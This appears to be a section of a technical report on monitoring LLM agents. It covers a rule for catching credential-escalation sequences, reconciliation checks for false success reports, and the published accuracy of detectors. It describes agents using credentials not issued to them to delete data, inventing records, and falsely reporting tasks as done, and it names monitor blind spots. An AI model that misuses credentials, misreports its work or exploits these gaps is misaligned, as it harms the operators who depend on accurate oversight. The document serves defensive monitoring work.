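Some harmful actions follow a recognisable series of steps. An agent fails to log in, searches for another credential, uses what it finds and then does something destructive. Each step is common and often innocent, but the sequence is a strong warning. A rule for it might look like this:

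```
within one agent session, in this order, over 30 minutes:
  1. a login or API call fails for lack of permission
  2. the agent searches files for a key, token or password
  3. a call uses, for the first time, a credential
     that nobody issued for this task
  4. a call deletes, overwrites, pays or changes permissions

after step 2:    alert, and hold the next call that matches 3
held call only reads data:     allow it and keep watching
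held call also matches 4:      refuse it and pause the agent
any later call that matches 4: refuse it and pause the agent
```

The rule has to act before step 4 because the damage may be final. The complete pattern of four events is the best evidence, but an alert that waited for it would come after the loss. It may even be impossible to act between steps 3 and 4. At PocketOS, the agent first used the token to send the deletion request, so steps 3 and 4 were a single call. The rule therefore takes effect after the search for credentials and holds the next request that uses an unfamiliar one.

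Only software that calls pass through, such as a policy gate, can hold a call, because a program that reads logs runs after the call has been made. Uber's system collects most of its data once an hour, which is often enough for an investigation but far too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

*TrajAD* (2026) describes a faster detector that examines each step as the agent works and can halt the run before the next one. It receives each action together with its result, so the action has already run. It could therefore prevent the deletion only if it flagged an earlier step, such as the search for a token, as abnormal.

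Detectors that learn from behaviour also tend to need several steps of evidence. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a detector found 57% of failures in one set of runs but only 38% in another, with the same allowance for false alarms. Most of the difference came from the number of steps after the failure began, typically eight in the first set and four in the second. When the number of steps was equal, the rates were 56% and 53%. A fixed rule is less flexible, but it can act on the first matching call.

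The rule will sometimes stop legitimate work. If a token expires overnight, a coding agent might get a permission error in the morning, read the settings file where its owner put the new token, and delete some old test data. Those actions match all four steps. Registering the new token for the task would prevent this false alarm. Letting read-only calls through also reduces disruption, although a company with very confidential data might prefer to refuse any use of an unfamiliar credential.

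An agent can also hide step 2 without intending to. If it runs a script that searches the disk, the agent's log will contain that one command but none of the files the script opened. Bühler and colleagues fill this gap by recording the system calls of every program the agent starts. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file, so the recording will show that a private key was read, whichever of those programs read it.

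When the rule fires, *SoK* recommends revoking short-lived credentials and restricting the agent to simulated actions, while keeping its session for investigators. The rule does not catch an agent that already has a powerful token. It also misses the second payment of INV-2291, because the agent never looks for a credential there.

### When every call looks normal

A silent integrity failure, such as an invented record or a false report of success, may involve no suspicious call. The agent uses its own token, stays on task and works at its usual rate, so the reliable way to find the problem is to check the outcome.

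Suppose the accounts agent reports that it has paid this week's twelve invoices, including INV-2291. The company compares three records:

| Record | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 12 | £31,460 |
| The accounting ledger | 12 invoices marked as paid | £31,460 |
| The bank statement | 13 | £35,640 |

The agent's report matches the ledger, so a check that stopped there would find nothing. The bank statement shows one more payment than the ledger and a total that is £4,180 higher, which is the amount of INV-2291. The company should match individual payments as well as totals, because the totals would still agree if the agent had paid one supplier £500 too much and another £500 too little.

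To detect records that an agent invented, investigators need to compare them with something the agent did not create. A ledger can balance even when it includes an invoice the agent made up. Checking the invoice against a purchase order wouldn't expose it if the agent could write those too, but counting the goods in the warehouse might.

For other actions, the check tests the state of the system afterwards. After a migration, a program could restore a few files from the new copy and compare them with the originals before anyone deletes the old volume. A message that the copy job has finished isn't enough. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the requested change was still unfinished. Overstated success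 made up 69% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

False reports of success are common when agents fail. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations in which a program had compared the final database with the correct result. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those, or about 6% of all conversations, they told the customer that the work was done. In one example, an airline agent said it had refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database contained no refund.

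Agents reported between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (a Qwen model) of their failures as successes. Newer models may do better. The share was only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that outside checks help, but Advani cautions that only one set of tasks allowed them.

One possible cause is training. If the people or programs that grade a model's work reward a convincing summary, the model may learn to report tasks as complete whether or not it finished them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) proposes this explanation but does not test it.

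Asking another model to read the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani measured how often a detector gave a false success a more suspicious score than a genuine one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The best of five judge models did so 64% of the time, apparently because the judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages. A much simpler classifier, based on word frequencies, reached about 83%. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this isn't evidence about the latest models, but any judge that reads only the conversation can't check what is in the database.

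Advani also reports that if reviewers checked the most suspicious 10% of conversations, they would find 72% of false successes using the classifier but only 13% using the best judge. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage because nearly half of its test cases were false successes, so flagging a tenth of the cases could have found about a fifth of the false successes at most. The classifier is useful for deciding which conversations to check first, although half of those it flagged were false alarms. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends checking the agent's actions directly against the state of the system.

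Reviewers who don't have time to check every agent's report should start with those that claim success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, the records contradicted nine of the coding agents' final reports, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure was false. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent has little reason to invent a failure.

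Outcome checks come too late to prevent the action. A daily reconciliation may find the duplicate payment in time to ask for the money back, but Okafor may already have bought a second policy. Some work also has no independent record to compare with. If an agent summarises a contract and leaves out a clause, somebody has to read the contract to notice the omission.

### Why most alerts can be false

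Even an accurate detector can overwhelm reviewers with false alerts, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would produce 19 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones.

Now suppose the company applies the same detector only to high-impact actions, such as large payments, deletions and changes to permissions. There are 4,000 of these a day, and they include 16 of the 20 harmful actions.

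| | All actions | High-impact actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmful actions among them | 20 | 16 |
| True alerts | 19 | 15 |
| False alerts | 2,000 | 40 |
| Alerts that are true | Fewer than 1 in 100 | More than 1 in 4 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | 5 |

At five minutes per alert, checking everything would take about 21 people working full time. The narrower version takes one person less than five hours, but the detector never examines four of the 20 harmful actions and misses about one of the other 16.

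To get only 40 false alerts while checking every action, the company would need to cut its detector's false alarm rate fiftyfold, to 0.02%. Narrowing the scope is usually easier. If the company has ranked its actions well, the four unexamined ones should cause fairly small losses, which spending caps and reconciliation may limit or catch.

The company should still log all 200,000 actions. The rule for unfamiliar credentials, for instance, depends on a failed login and a file search, neither of which is a high-impact action.

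### How well detectors have performed

Few published studies of detectors use data from a working company. The main exception is by Li and colleagues, whose system had run at Uber for more than ten months. It covered over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. A language model quickly screens each session. A second model investigates anything suspicious and can consult the tools' source code, company policies and descriptions of known attacks.

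Of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts, 34% were true and 49% were false. The other 17% correctly detected activity that was harmless, mostly the company's own security testing. False alarms came largely from long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. Nobody knows how many harmful sessions the system missed, because analysts reviewed only the sessions it flagged.

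Most other results come from benchmarks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on recorded agent sessions, some containing attacks. The table compares the classifier that performed best on Zavrak's main dataset with the two systems described above.

| Detector | Test data | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 302 tasks based partly on Uber's experience | 67% | 0 of 260 harmless tasks |
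| Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, 93 tasks | 100% | 3 of 55 harmless tasks |
| Zavrak | RAS-Eval, recorded sessions | 93% | 7% |
| Zavrak | ATBench, shorter sessions with subtler attacks | 64% | 27% |
| Bühler and colleagues | Agents given malicious instructions and scripts | 4 of 5 types | None in 50 runs |

Uber's benchmark produced no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, but the true rate could still be about 1%. At 10,000 sessions a day, a 1% rate would mean around 100 false alerts daily, and Zavrak's 7% rate would mean about 700.

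Zavrak also tested what information a detector needs. Given only tool names, response lengths and a crude fingerprint of the arguments, a neural network ranked an attacked session above a normal one 64% of the time. With the text of the arguments and responses, it did so 92% of the time, and the best classifier reached 97.5%. Leaving arguments out of a log therefore makes both detection and investigation much harder.

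Even when it read the text, the neural network detected just 37% of attacks that changed only the inputs to a tool, such as replacing the account number in an otherwise normal payment. Zavrak's detector also works only after a session has finished.

Published accuracy figures can be inflated, too. If sessions from the same task appear in both the training and the test data, a detector can learn to recognise the task. In Zavrak's experiment, this raised the figure from 64% to 90%. A buyer should ask whether a supplier tested its detector on tasks that were not in its training data.

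All the detectors in the table look mainly for attacks or breaches of policy, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would catch duplicate payments or misread emails. Uber's experience doesn't show this either, because the most common true alerts there concerned passwords and keys that employees or agents had exposed. Often the secret had already left the company by the time an analyst saw the alert. Uber therefore added what is essentially DLP inside the agent's loop, a check that scans each prompt for secrets before the agent sends it to a model. The check uses fixed patterns and a test for random-looking text, and 206 of the 212 credentials it flagged were real.
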